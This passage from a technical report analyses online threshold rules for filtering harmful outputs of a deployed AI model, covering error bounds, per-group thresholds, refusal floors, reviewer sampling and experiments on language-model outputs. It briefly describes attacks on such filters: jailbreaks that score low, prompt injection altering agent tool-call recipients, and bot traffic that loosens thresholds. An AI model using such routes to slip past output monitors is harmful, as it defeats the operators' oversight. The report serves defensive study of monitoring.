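| Week | 7,000,000 | 7,000 | 7,101 | 3,007,100 |
| 30 days | 30,000,000 | 30,000 | 30,101 | 3,030,100 |

With immediate verdicts, the long-run guarantee is also a good daily guarantee. It is weak for a single minute, in which 15% of outputs could be harmful. If verdicts arrive three days late, it sets no useful limit for any window shorter than three days.

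Wang and Hyndman derive a similar bound for multi-step PID control and AcMCP. Let D_n be their limit on the total excess or shortfall of errors after n forecasts with known outcomes, which is c·g(n) + h. For a window of m forecasts that begins after n of them, the error rate can differ from the target by at most

(D_{n+m} + D_n)/m.

This allows for the worst case, in which the total is as far below target as possible when the window begins and as far above as possible when it ends. The limit D_n also grows with time. With the constants used earlier for daily forecasts, D_n is about 127 errors after 1,000 days. The bound for the last 30 of those days is then about 250 excess errors, which is no restriction. Wang and Hyndman acknowledge that their bound may be uninformative for windows of fixed length. The bound becomes tight only for windows that lengthen faster than the sum of the two limits.

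### Why no rule can cover each individual request

Even immediate verdicts can't guarantee the error rate for one particular request. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise form of the impossibility result mentioned earlier, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method's prediction intervals contain the true value with probability 1 − α for almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then the intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly. Online rules face the same limit because they must also handle independent draws from a single distribution.

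A similar argument applies to a content filter. Suppose one request always produces a harmful output and makes up one in a billion requests. A calibration set of 6,000 outputs has a 0.0006% chance of including it. The operator's data will almost certainly be the same whether that request is dangerous or harmless, so the filter must treat it the same way in both cases. To keep the harm rate for that request at or below 0.1%, the filter would have to withhold the output at least 99.9% of the time. Any other rare request could be just as dangerous, so the filter would have to withhold nearly everything.

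Estimating the danger of each request is difficult for the same reason. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a given input, and the probability that a request leads to harm is such an average.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, that the error rate is at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to tighten the overall target to αδ. If a group that large had an error rate above α, its errors alone would push the overall rate above αδ. To hold 0.1% in every group with at least 1% of requests, the assistant would need an overall target of 0.001%, or 10 harmful releases a day. Their main theorem shows that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data.

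Adding assumptions may not help much either. Opoku and Banahene assume that the risk scores of different prompts are independent given the prompts' features. They then show that the probability of the current prompt's score exceeding the threshold is at most the sum of the working level, a term for drift and a term for sampling error. With the effective sample size from their MMLU test (375 past prompts), the sampling term alone is 11.5 percentage points, which already exceeds the 10% target. The working level may also be well above the target when the prompt arrives.

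### A small group that bears most of the harm

Suppose 1% of the assistant's outputs are in a language that the scorer handles badly. On a typical day, the numbers might look like this.

| Language | Outputs | Harmful before filtering | Harmful and withheld | Harmful and released | Rate of harmful releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-scored languages | 990,000 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
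| Badly scored language | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 9% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The overall rate is exactly on target, so the online rule leaves the threshold roughly where it is. But 90% of the harmful releases occur in 1% of the traffic, so the rate there is 90 times the target. This could continue indefinitely without breaking the long-run guarantee or any of the window bounds.

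Improving the scorer for the other languages would make things worse for this group. If harmful releases in those languages fell from 100 to 50, the total would drop to 950. The threshold would then rise until the total was back at about 1,000, letting through more harmful outputs in the badly scored language.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a group that makes up a share p of the total can have a rate as high as α/p while the overall rate stays at α. Here, α is 0.1% and p is 1%, so the group's rate can be as high as 10%.

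Random reviews would reveal a difference this large if the operator recorded the language of each output. About 20 of the 2,000 outputs reviewed each day would be in the badly scored language. In a week, reviewers would find about 14 harmful releases, 13 of them in that language. Smaller differences, or differences affecting groups that nobody thinks to record, would be much harder to notice.

### A separate threshold for each group

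The simplest remedy is to run the online rule separately for each group. Each verdict then updates only its own group's threshold, and the bounds that applied to the whole stream now apply to each group. With immediate verdicts and a step size of 0.01, a group with T_g outputs has at most 0.001 × T_g + 101 harmful releases.

Small groups take longer to benefit from the guarantee. The badly scored language has a quota of only 10 harmful releases a day, so the allowance of 101 equals about ten days of quota. The guarantee limits its harmful release rate to 1.1% after one day and 0.11% after 101 days. Each group also has its own allowance, so with 100 groups the total excess could reach 10,100 harmful releases.

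A user may belong to more than one group, such as a language group and an age group. In that case, the system can apply the lowest threshold among the output's groups. It then releases nothing to a group whose own threshold is below 0, which is the only property the proof requires.

Groups with equal harm rates may still receive very unequal service. Before filtering, 10% of the outputs in the badly scored language are harmful. If the scorer were no better than chance in that language, the assistant could release only 1% of those outputs without exceeding a harm rate of 0.1%. A better scorer would help this group far more than a separate threshold would.

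Rahman and colleagues tested separate thresholds on the tool calls of AI agents. A call to send an email has several fields, and hidden instructions on a web page can do far more damage by changing the recipient than by changing the body. The method sorts fields into roles, such as "target" (a recipient or account), "credential" and "content", and calibrates a static threshold for each role. A violation occurs when the system lets through a field that an attacker has changed. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of target fields.

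On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, violations got through in 10.5% of target fields under a single 10% limit across all fields, and in none under separate limits. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall violation rate under the same limit was 2.9%, but the system let through every target field that had been attacked.

Rahman and colleagues also tested several ways of weighting the errors under a single threshold on six models, with a 1% limit for target fields. These either exceeded the limit, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or cut utility to as little as 0.4% on one model. Separate thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, with utility between 9.4% and 14.9%. The detection score in this comparison had partial access to the attacker's text, so the utility figures are probably optimistic.

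Each separately calibrated group needs its own verdicts. Static calibration with n verdicts cannot certify a rate below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them shows a harmful release. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 verdicts per group, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. Credential fields were too rare to supply even 99 verdicts, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk roles. At 20 reviews a day, collecting 999 verdicts for the assistant's badly scored language would take 50 days.

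### Thresholds that vary with the request

If the operator doesn't know which groups matter, the threshold can depend on the features of each request. *ReCIRC* (2026) describes a static version that estimates how the risk for each input changes with the threshold, then gives each input the threshold at which its estimated risk equals a shared budget. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024), also static, replaces the single threshold with a function that can depend on both the input and the label. Its guarantees can cover groups of inputs or groups of labels.

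Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, present an online version called L-ARC. The threshold for a request with features x is λ_t(x) = c_t + f_t(x), where c_t is shared by all requests and f_t(x) is a local adjustment. In terms of a release threshold, the updates are

c_{t+1} = c_t − η_t(L_t − α)

f_{t+1}(x) = (1 − ρη_t) f_t(x) − η_t(L_t − α) k(x, X_t).

Here X_t is the latest request and ρ is a small constant that makes old adjustments fade. The function k measures how similar x is to X_t, and it falls from κ when they are identical towards 0 as they become less alike. With κ = 1 and a step of 0.01, a harmful release lowers the threshold by about 0.01 for unrelated requests and 0.02 for nearly identical ones.

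L-ARC has two guarantees when its step sizes shrink as 1/√t. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the average of the thresholds over time eventually controls the risk in each region of similar requests, up to a gap that grows with κ. For arbitrary bounded inputs, the average loss over T steps differs from its target by at most κB plus a constant divided by √T, where B is the largest possible loss.

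The κB term doesn't shrink over time, and it makes the second guarantee useless at the default settings. With κ = 1 and a yes-or-no loss, the guarantee allows the average loss to differ from the target by 1, which is the whole range of the loss. Reducing κ to 0.001 cuts the term to 0.1%, which is as large as the assistant's target. But a harmful release would then lower the threshold for an identical request by only 0.1% more than for an unrelated one, so the method would hardly be local.

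L-ARC's results are better than this bound suggests. In the main test, Zecchin and Simeone calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 2,098 images from five sources, aiming to miss 10% of tumour pixels. After calibration with a single online threshold, the miss rate on new images ranged from 8% for one source to 32% for another. L-ARC made the rates much more even, mainly by marking larger areas as possible tumour in images from the hardest source.

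Another experiment compared L-ARC with separate thresholds in a simulated wireless network, where the task was to choose radio beams for users at different locations. Using one threshold for users near the transmitter and another for users far from it still left service uneven across the area, apparently because two groups were too coarse for this problem. L-ARC gave satisfactory signal quality throughout the area and needed fewer beams.

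L-ARC needs features chosen so that requests with similar features carry similar risks. It also has to store every past input it learns from and compare each new request with all of them. If it learned from every output of the assistant, it would have 100 million stored inputs after 100 days. Zecchin and Simeone describe a variant that uses less memory but leave its statistical guarantees to future work.

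### Controlling the worst losses

Another approach is to control conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of the average loss over all outputs. CVaR at level β is the average loss over the worst 1 − β of outputs, so no group or day that makes up at least that share of the outputs can have a higher average loss. Controlling CVaR at β = 99% therefore limits the average loss for every group or day with at least 1% of the outputs, including groups that nobody has identified.

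For a yes-or-no loss, controlling CVaR is equivalent to the crude solution described earlier. CVaR is then the overall rate of harmful releases divided by 1 − β, capped at 1, so keeping CVaR at α means keeping the overall rate at α(1 − β).

CVaR is more informative when verdicts include a severity score for the harm. Suppose one system releases outputs with a severity of 0.1 in 10% of cases, and another releases outputs with a severity of 1 in 1% of cases. Both have an average severity of 0.01, but at β = 99% the first has a CVaR of 0.1 and the second has a CVaR of 1.

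Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, control CVaR online. Let R_t be the severity of the released output, or 0 if the system withheld it. The method keeps an estimate c_t of the severity that separates the worst 1 − β of outputs from the rest, and updates the threshold by

ℓ_t = c_t + max(R_t − c_t, 0)/(1 − β)

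λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(ℓ_t − α).

A second online procedure adjusts c_t after every output. Suppose β = 0.85, the CVaR target is 0.1, γ = 0.05 and c_t = 0.05. An output with severity 0.65 then gives ℓ_t = 4.05 and lowers the threshold by about 0.2. An output with severity 0.05 or less raises it by 0.0025.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from Llama 3.2-3B to prompts that often lead to toxic text, with these same values of β, γ and the target. Toxicity was stable in one run, rose gradually in a second, and made sudden jumps in a third. CVaR settled close to 0.1 in all three. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept CVaR well below the target by withholding far more responses than necessary. A public toxicity classifier provided the severity scores in place of human reviewers, and the filter used a deliberately biased version of the same classifier. A real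 operator would need a severity score for every released output before handling the next one.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, but the excess it permits over the target shrinks only as 1/√T, compared with 1/T for an average loss. With the settings above and a threshold that starts at 1, the proof's constants give a bound on CVaR that exceeds the target by about 0.17 after 10,000 outputs and 0.015 after a million. The constants grow rapidly for rarer outcomes. If the target applied to the worst 0.1% of the assistant's outputs, the permitted excess after 100 days would be about 25, which guarantees nothing because no loss can be higher than 1.

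## How have these methods performed on language-model outputs when the data shift?

Online updates have generally kept the average error rate near its target when the data shift. Adding an analysis of the incoming prompts has improved results very little. When the raw error rate is far above the target, any update method must refuse many requests to meet it. A controller can also meet its target across all requests while the error rate among the outputs that users see is far higher.

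### Weighting past prompts by similarity

Opoku and Banahene built PromptShift-CRC to improve on plain ACI by calibrating on past prompts that resemble the current one. The risk scores of earlier medical questions, for example, should predict the risk of a new medical question better than the scores of coding questions do. The method represents each prompt as a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

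1. It weights each prompt in a pool of past prompts (768 on the larger streams) by exp(−d²/h²). Here d is the distance to the current prompt and h is a typical distance between prompts. A past prompt at distance h gets 37% of the weight of an identical one, and a prompt at distance 2h gets 2%.
2. It computes the weighted average distance from the current prompt to the pool and turns it into a number g between 0 and 1. On the real data, g is 0.82 if the average distance is half of h and 0.10 if it is 2h.
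3. It gives a share g of the total weight to the similarity weights and spreads the rest equally over the most recent prompts. An unfamiliar prompt therefore gets a threshold based mainly on recent traffic.
4. It sets the threshold at a weighted quantile of past risk scores. Once the new score arrives, it changes the working error level by the usual ACI update.

As in the MMLU test described earlier, this threshold is an upper limit on the risk score, not a release threshold, and the target violation rate is 10% of steps.

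### Why average coverage cannot rank the methods

The long-run bound is the same for any weights, so even a rule that gave the most weight to the least similar prompts would cover 90% of scores in the long run. The weights can only affect how the method behaves over short periods and how high its ceiling has to be.

Opoku and Banahene therefore measured violations just after a shift, usually over the next 150 steps. By the window identity, any excess violations in that period come from a fall in the working level. They also recorded the average ceiling, because a method can reduce violations just by setting a higher ceiling, which triggers more unnecessary interventions.

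Five synthetic generators, each run with 30 random seeds, changed the prompts and their risks at three points in the stream. In a test on real outputs, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text, and a public classifier scored each continuation. The experiment split the prompts into four bands by their own toxicity and presented the bands as blocks in all 24 orders. The 90th percentile of the continuations' toxicity was 0.004 in the lowest band and 0.583 in the highest, so the correct ceiling differed widely between blocks.

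| Method | Synthetic: coverage | Synthetic: violations after a shift | Toxicity: coverage | Toxicity: violations after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static calibration | 33.4% | 80.2% | 86.7% | 14.4% |
| Rolling window, no update | 85.4% | 31.1% | 90.1% | 11.4% |
| ACI with a short window | 90.1% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 87.9% | 21.4% | 90.4% | 11.2% |
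| PromptShift-CRC without similarity weights | 90.1% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 9.5% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 90.6% | 9.7% |

On toxicity, every online method reached the 90% coverage target, but static calibration averaged only 86.7%. Its coverage varied widely with the order of the prompts. When they ran from least to most toxic, it covered only 69.5% of scores. In the reverse order it covered 99.7%, because it kept a ceiling of about 0.98 that it had learned from the most toxic prompts. That ceiling would have triggered an intervention on every step.

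The online correction worked quickly after a toxicity shift, with a violation rate of 12.1% over the first 25 steps and 9.0% over the next 125. Results were similar when a second small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generated the continuations and a different classifier scored them. In that test, static calibration had 86.3% coverage, and PromptShift-CRC had violations on 9.2% of the steps after a shift.

### The update does most of the work

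Removing the online update from PromptShift-CRC more than doubled its violations after a synthetic shift, while removing the similarity weights had almost no effect. PromptShift-CRC beat short-window ACI on toxicity by half a percentage point, but ACI with a longer window did at least as well. The gain therefore seems to come from using more past prompts rather than from choosing similar ones.

One reason is that the weights barely distinguished between prompts. On toxicity, they were about as uneven as equal weights on 727 of the 768 past prompts and zero weight on the rest. When the current prompt came from the most toxic band, a past prompt from that band got only 1.03 times the weight of one from elsewhere. Opoku and Banahene then made the weighting much sharper, which reduced the equivalent number of prompts from 727 to 67, and also ran streams in which the same kinds of prompt kept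 returning. Neither change produced a consistent gain. Of 160 comparisons, two met the standard for success they had set in advance, and both came from a rule with unusually high ceilings.

Topic may also be a poor guide to risk. On the MMLU exam questions, the median risk ranged from 0.097 to 0.551 across four subject areas, but the 90th percentile hardly changed. Static calibration therefore covered 90.0%, and the weights had no error to correct. The online methods also performed similarly on TruthfulQA, for the same reason. With a 30% target on MMLU, the correct ceiling did vary, from 0.543 to 0.785, but the weights still didn't help.

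DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once, was the strongest method on the synthetic streams. It had fewer violations after a shift than PromptShift-CRC and a lower average ceiling (0.741 versus 0.760), although part of its advantage came from covering slightly more than the target. On MMLU, it had 9.0% violations versus 9.8% for PromptShift-CRC, with a slightly higher ceiling.

The toxicity results are harder to rank. DtACI was slightly worse than PromptShift-CRC on both measures, with more violations and a higher ceiling (0.194 against 0.185). Opoku and Banahene still rank DtACI higher because they compare each method with plain ACI at the same average ceiling. That comparison seems to favor DtACI on this stream, because the ACI windows with higher ceilings also tended to have more violations, which gave a method with a high ceiling an easier benchmark.

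One practical advantage of PromptShift-CRC is that nobody has to choose its window. For plain ACI, the shortest window tested was best on the synthetic streams and the longest was best on toxicity. PromptShift-CRC usually ranked near the middle of the ACI windows and always beat the worst one. L-ARC, whose threshold varies with the request, was less reliable. With its default settings, its violation rate after a synthetic shift was 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of plain ACI at the same average ceiling, and it had no consistent advantage on real outputs.

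The distance between new and old prompts can be computed without verdicts, but it did not work well as an early warning of violations. On MMLU it predicted violations barely better than chance. On toxicity, the tenth of prompts farthest from the old ones had a violation rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest.

None of these experiments tested a release rule. Only 4.1% of GPT-2's continuations had a toxicity score above 0.5. If we count those as harmful, a filter could meet a 10% harm target by releasing everything. Meeting the target is harder when the raw harm rate is above it.

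### The refusal floor

Suppose a fraction μ of outputs is harmful before filtering, and the operator wants at most a fraction α of released outputs to be harmful. Let w be the fraction of all outputs that the system withholds. Kotte finds the smallest possible w by counting harmful outputs in two places.

- The released outputs make up a fraction 1 − w of the total, so they can contain harmful outputs equal to at most α(1 − w) of the total.
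- The withheld outputs can contain at most w, which happens if every one of them is harmful.

Together these must account for all the harmful outputs, so

μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w.

Rearranging gives the refusal floor,

w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The argument holds however the system chooses what to withhold, so neither better calibration nor a better update rule can get below the floor. It also holds for losses between 0 and 1. If losses cannot exceed some M below 1, each withheld output accounts for a loss of at most M, and the denominator becomes M − α.

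Kotte calculates the minimum share of outputs a model must withhold to meet a 10% target on several tasks. When finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24 and must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the smaller model was wrong 84% of the time and must withhold at least 82.2%.

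A real system will usually withhold more than this minimum, because reaching it requires a scorer that ranks the worst outputs correctly. If the scorer is no better than chance, every selection of outputs has the same harm rate μ, and the system can meet the target only by releasing nothing.

### Harm per request and harm per released output

The floor above applies to harm per released output (emitted risk). The online rule that sets the release threshold controls harm per request (effective risk), and the floor for that risk is only μ − α.

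The table below shows the difference for 1,000 requests, a raw harm rate of 40% and a target of 10%. In each row, the system withholds as few outputs as the target and the scorer allow.

| Scorer | Target applies to | Withheld | Released | Harmful and released | Harm per request | Harm per released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | requests | 300 | 700 | 100 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Perfect | released outputs | 333 | 667 | 67 | 6.7% | 10% |
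| Useless | requests | 750 | 250 | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| Useless | released outputs | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | none released |

In the third row, the controller meets its target exactly, but only by releasing fewer outputs. The outputs it releases are no safer than they would be without the filter. In general, if a controller holds harm per request at α and releases a share p of outputs, the rate of harm among the released outputs is α/p.

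For the hypothetical assistant, the harm rates per request and per released output are close on an ordinary day. It withholds 4.4% of outputs, so a rate of 0.1% per request is 0.105% per released output. The rates differ much more during the attack described earlier, in which a jailbreak works on 1% of requests and its outputs get low harm scores. The assistant can then release only about a tenth of its outputs, or 100,000 a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The rate per request is still 0.1%, but 1% of released outputs are harmful.

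Counting per request also gives attackers a way to loosen the filter. Each withheld output has a loss of zero, so it raises the threshold a little, just as a harmless answer does. If a bot sent a million extra requests a day that the assistant always refused, the quota of harmful releases would double from 1,000 to 2,000. An operator who counts this way should probably exclude traffic that looks automated.

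An operator can control harm per released output by updating the threshold only after a release. The one-step proof still works, with the number of released outputs in place of T. With a step size of 0.01 and immediate verdicts, the number of harmful outputs released would exceed 0.1% of all releases by at most 101. However, once the threshold falls below 0, the assistant releases nothing, so the threshold never updates and releases never resume. To resume them safely, the operator would need verdicts on withheld outputs as well. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) also targets the rate among outputs acted on, but aims for a guarantee at every round instead of a long-run average.

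### When the raw error rate is above the target

Kotte's largest experiment had no data shift. It covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were extracting names, producing structured data, answering questions and taking multiple-choice exams, and the targets ranged from 5% to 20%. The most successful of three static methods could certify a threshold in 80 cases, or 11.2%. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the main test data. Most of the failures to certify are explained by raw error rates, which averaged between 3% and 80% depending on the dataset.

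Separate, smaller experiments tested ACI under shift. In one, 25 configurations were calibrated on the first 60% of a dataset and run on the last 40%. Some of the datasets were ordered by publication date or source, so their topics changed over the sequence. Static calibration missed its target in 15 of the 25 configurations (60%), and ACI missed in one (4%). Another experiment made the data gradually harder by repeating high-risk examples up to three times. Violations under static calibration rose from 8% to 56% of configurations, while those under ACI stayed below 12%.

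The most severe test moved each system to a different dataset, for example from news articles to social media posts, without recalibrating it. In all 16 transfers, the raw loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, against a target of 10%. ACI exceeded the target for emitted risk on 14 of them at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Static calibration also exceeded it on 14. At a step size of 0.01, ACI released nothing on the two transfers where it met the target.

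Kotte attributes the failures to the difference between the two denominators. ACI controls effective risk, so emitted risk should settle near α/p, which is above the target whenever the system withholds anything. This explanation is correct, so no step size could have fixed the problem.

But it doesn't explain why ACI also missed the target for effective risk on 11 of the 16 transfers at a step size of 0.01. The update rule, as printed, appears to have the wrong sign. Kotte's system releases an output when its confidence score is above a threshold, and the update lowers that threshold after a wrong answer, which makes the next release more likely. A rule like this tends to release either everything or nothing eventually.

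The results look like what such a rule would produce. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model released 83% of its answers and got 79% of those wrong, so it released wrong answers to about 66% of all questions. A rule with the correct sign could have exceeded the target by only about 100 wrong answers, or a few percentage points of the 3,610 questions, unless most scores sat at the very top of the scale, where Kotte's clamp stops the threshold. The average withholding rate also fell from 59% to 26% with larger steps, whereas a working controller would have withheld more as the errors arrived.

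The cross-dataset test is therefore weak evidence about ACI, although the refusal floor means any method would have had to withhold a large share of outputs. The drop from 60% to 4% is more encouraging but open to the same doubt, because a rule that drifts towards releasing nothing would also have very few violations. That result needs to be read alongside the share of outputs withheld.

Kotte also tested a monitor that withholds outputs unless it can certify the emitted risk at some threshold. It had no violations on the same 16 transfers, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of outputs. It needs a verdict on every output, including withheld ones. Kotte argues that this extra feedback is essential, but the proof doesn't establish that. In the proof, an adversary defeats any method that sees verdicts only on released outputs by making the first released output harmful. The same adversary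 would defeat a method with full feedback, since no verdict arrives until after the release. Full feedback is still clearly useful for learning when it is safe to release more.

### Adapting to new prompts without new verdicts

All the online rules so far learn from verdicts after deployment. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without them. It splits each response into individual claims and removes those whose factuality score is below a threshold. In an answer about Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, for example, it removed the claim that the program is "open-source" and kept the rest. A response counts as an error if it still contains a false claim, and the target error rate is 10%.

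CoFact sets the threshold from a labelled calibration set and reweights the examples as traffic changes. If medical questions become twice as common, the medical examples should count twice as much. CoFact estimates these weights from unlabelled prompts and responses. It runs several estimators that learn over periods of different lengths and combines them according to their recent performance.

Hu and colleagues tested this on medical answers (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData). They simulated four patterns of drift over 2,000 steps, including a gradual change and sudden switches. The table gives the range of average results across the four patterns.

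| Data | Method | Responses with no false claim (target 90%) | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Static calibration | 81–83% | 91% |
| Medical answers | Static calibration with group guarantees | 94–95% | 36–40% |
| Medical answers | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
| Biographies | Static calibration | 88% | 78% |
| Biographies | Static calibration with group guarantees | 72–73% | 91% |
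| Biographies | CoFact | 90% | 75% |

A third test used WildChat+, a set of real user prompts in the order people sent them. The first half served as calibration data and the second as the test. CoFact fell short of the 90% target over the first 50 steps, improved as it processed more prompts, and was close to the target after about 150 steps. Static calibration stayed below the target. This is the most realistic drift in any of these experiments, though the test period had only a few hundred steps.

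The theory requires the relation between a response and its factuality to stay fixed. For harmful outputs, the equivalent assumption is that reviewers would always judge the same output to the same prompt in the same way, which is reasonable until the operator rewrites the content policy.

A second, more troublesome assumption is that no kind of prompt and response becomes more than some fixed number of times as common as it was in the calibration distribution. A new jailbreak can break this assumption by producing exchanges that were absent from that distribution, which no reweighting of old examples can represent. Online rules that use verdicts don't have this problem, because they react to the harm itself.

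The error bound is also loose for a rare harm. The gap between the average error rate and the target is at most of order

max(V^{2/3}/T^{2/3}, 1/T^{1/2}) + 1/n^{1/2},

ignoring logarithmic factors, where V is the total amount of drift over T steps and n is the number of calibration examples. If traffic keeps drifting at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T and the first term never shrinks. With 6,000 calibration examples, the last term is about 1.3% before any constants, or 13 times the assistant's target.

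### A test on AI agents

*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, a 2026 workshop paper by Zhang and Kang, uses safety failures as its loss. They tested Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and ChatGPT-Agent on web-browsing tasks. A coding run counted as unsafe if the program failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function. A browsing run was unsafe if, for example, the agent leaked sensitive information or visited an unauthorised site. Their online method takes the 95th percentile of the last 100 outcomes and smooths it over time. They report that its upper bound on the unsafe rate held 93.7% of the time for coding and 93.9% for browsing, slightly below the intended 95%.

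These figures are hard to interpret because the stated formula can't have produced the reported bound from yes-or-no outcomes. About 14% of the coding runs were unsafe, so if each outcome is 0 or 1, the 95th percentile is 1, but the reported bound averaged 0.158. The method also makes no correction when its bound fails, so it lacks the feedback that gives ACI its guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies a closely related problem, drift in the safety classifiers themselves.

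### How far these tests are from a deployed assistant

The PromptShift-CRC experiments used models that are small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Kotte's largest model had 72 billion. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but those errors might be harder for a scorer to recognise, so the results could be better or worse.

The difference in targets matters more, because most of these experiments aimed for an error rate of about 10%, a hundred times the assistant's 0.1%. PromptShift-CRC's weights changed the violation rate after a shift by less than one percentage point, which is negligible next to a 10% target but could be several times a 0.1% target. The same settings also could not work at 0.1%. A window of 256 past scores contains about 26 violations at a 10% rate, enough to estimate where the threshold should be, but at 0.1% it contains any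 violations only about a quarter of the time.

Researchers created most of the shifts artificially, by sorting benchmark questions into blocks, mixing two datasets or repeating difficult examples. WildChat+ preserves the real order of prompts, but none of the tests included attackers who watched what the filter blocked and changed their requests in response. The long-run bounds cover such attackers, so the average rate of harmful outputs should stay within them, but the good results just after a shift might not hold.

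Finally, the tests of online updates supplied a verdict after every step. The toxicity experiment treated the classifier's score as the ground truth, so it did not test the effect of a judge's errors. In that experiment, PromptShift-CRC recovered from most shifts within about 25 steps. The assistant's reviewers would need 18 minutes of traffic to sample 25 outputs, and their verdicts would arrive three days later. With a harm rate near 0.1%, a sample of 25 would almost always include no harmful releases.

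## How many verdicts does a bound on a rare harm need?

Published rates for single kinds of harmful output range from a few per 100,000 replies to about one per 1,000. An operator must review about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. An online rule can work when reviewers see only a small fraction of outputs, but its guarantee then holds only on average over the random choice of which outputs they review.

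### Published rates

The most detailed figures come from Williams and colleagues, who measured how often GPT-5.4 Thinking misbehaved in ChatGPT between 12 and 26 March 2026. They drew about 700,000 conversations at random, and a grader model judged the last reply in each. The last column shows how many cases the hypothetical assistant's reviewers would expect in a day if the assistant misbehaved at the same rates.

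| Category | Flagged replies per 100,000 | Expected in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 0.25 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 0.07 |

The assistant's target of 0.1% is close to the rate of the most common category here. Its reviewers would see unsafe help with self-harm about once every two weeks.

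These rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample left out business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Other published figures measure different things. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of risky situations, which the model may handle well or badly. OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 gives error rates on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them poorly, and warns that these rates don't represent average traffic.

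Social media platforms publish similar numbers for their users' posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21%, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier, an increase that Meta attributes to real-world events. The report's overview doesn't explain how Meta drew its sample. Better measurement can also make a harm appear to increase, which is how Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) explains an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram.

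### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction r of outputs is harmful and reviewers examine n outputs chosen at random. The probability that they find no harm is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If reviewers find no harm in n outputs, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

Reviewers will probably find at least one harmful output unless the true rate is well below the target. If the true rate is half the target, the operator should expect some harmful outputs and needs a larger sample to show that the rate is low enough. The last column below gives the number of reviews needed for an 80% chance of showing this when the true rate is half the target.

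| Rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Time at 2,000 a day | Reviews needed if the true rate is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 days | 19,400 (10 days) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days | 194,000 (97 days) |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 300 days | 3.9 million (5 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 41 years | 194 million (266 years) |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 700,000 messages, a behaviour at that rate would appear three or four times. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, OpenAI relies on adversarial testing and targeted analysis instead.

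Discovering an unfamiliar kind of harm takes more data than ruling out a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed they would recognise a new type of misbehaviour once it appeared ten times in their audit sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With 700,000 conversations, that gave a detection threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three gives 0.4 per 100,000 for the same sample size.

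Like static calibration, a clean sample describes only the traffic it came from, so the operator still needs an online rule.

### Weighting each verdict

If reviewers see only a random fraction p of outputs, each verdict can stand in for 1/p outputs. Let R_t be 1 if reviewers examine output t and 0 otherwise. Assuming for now that verdicts arrive immediately, the update becomes

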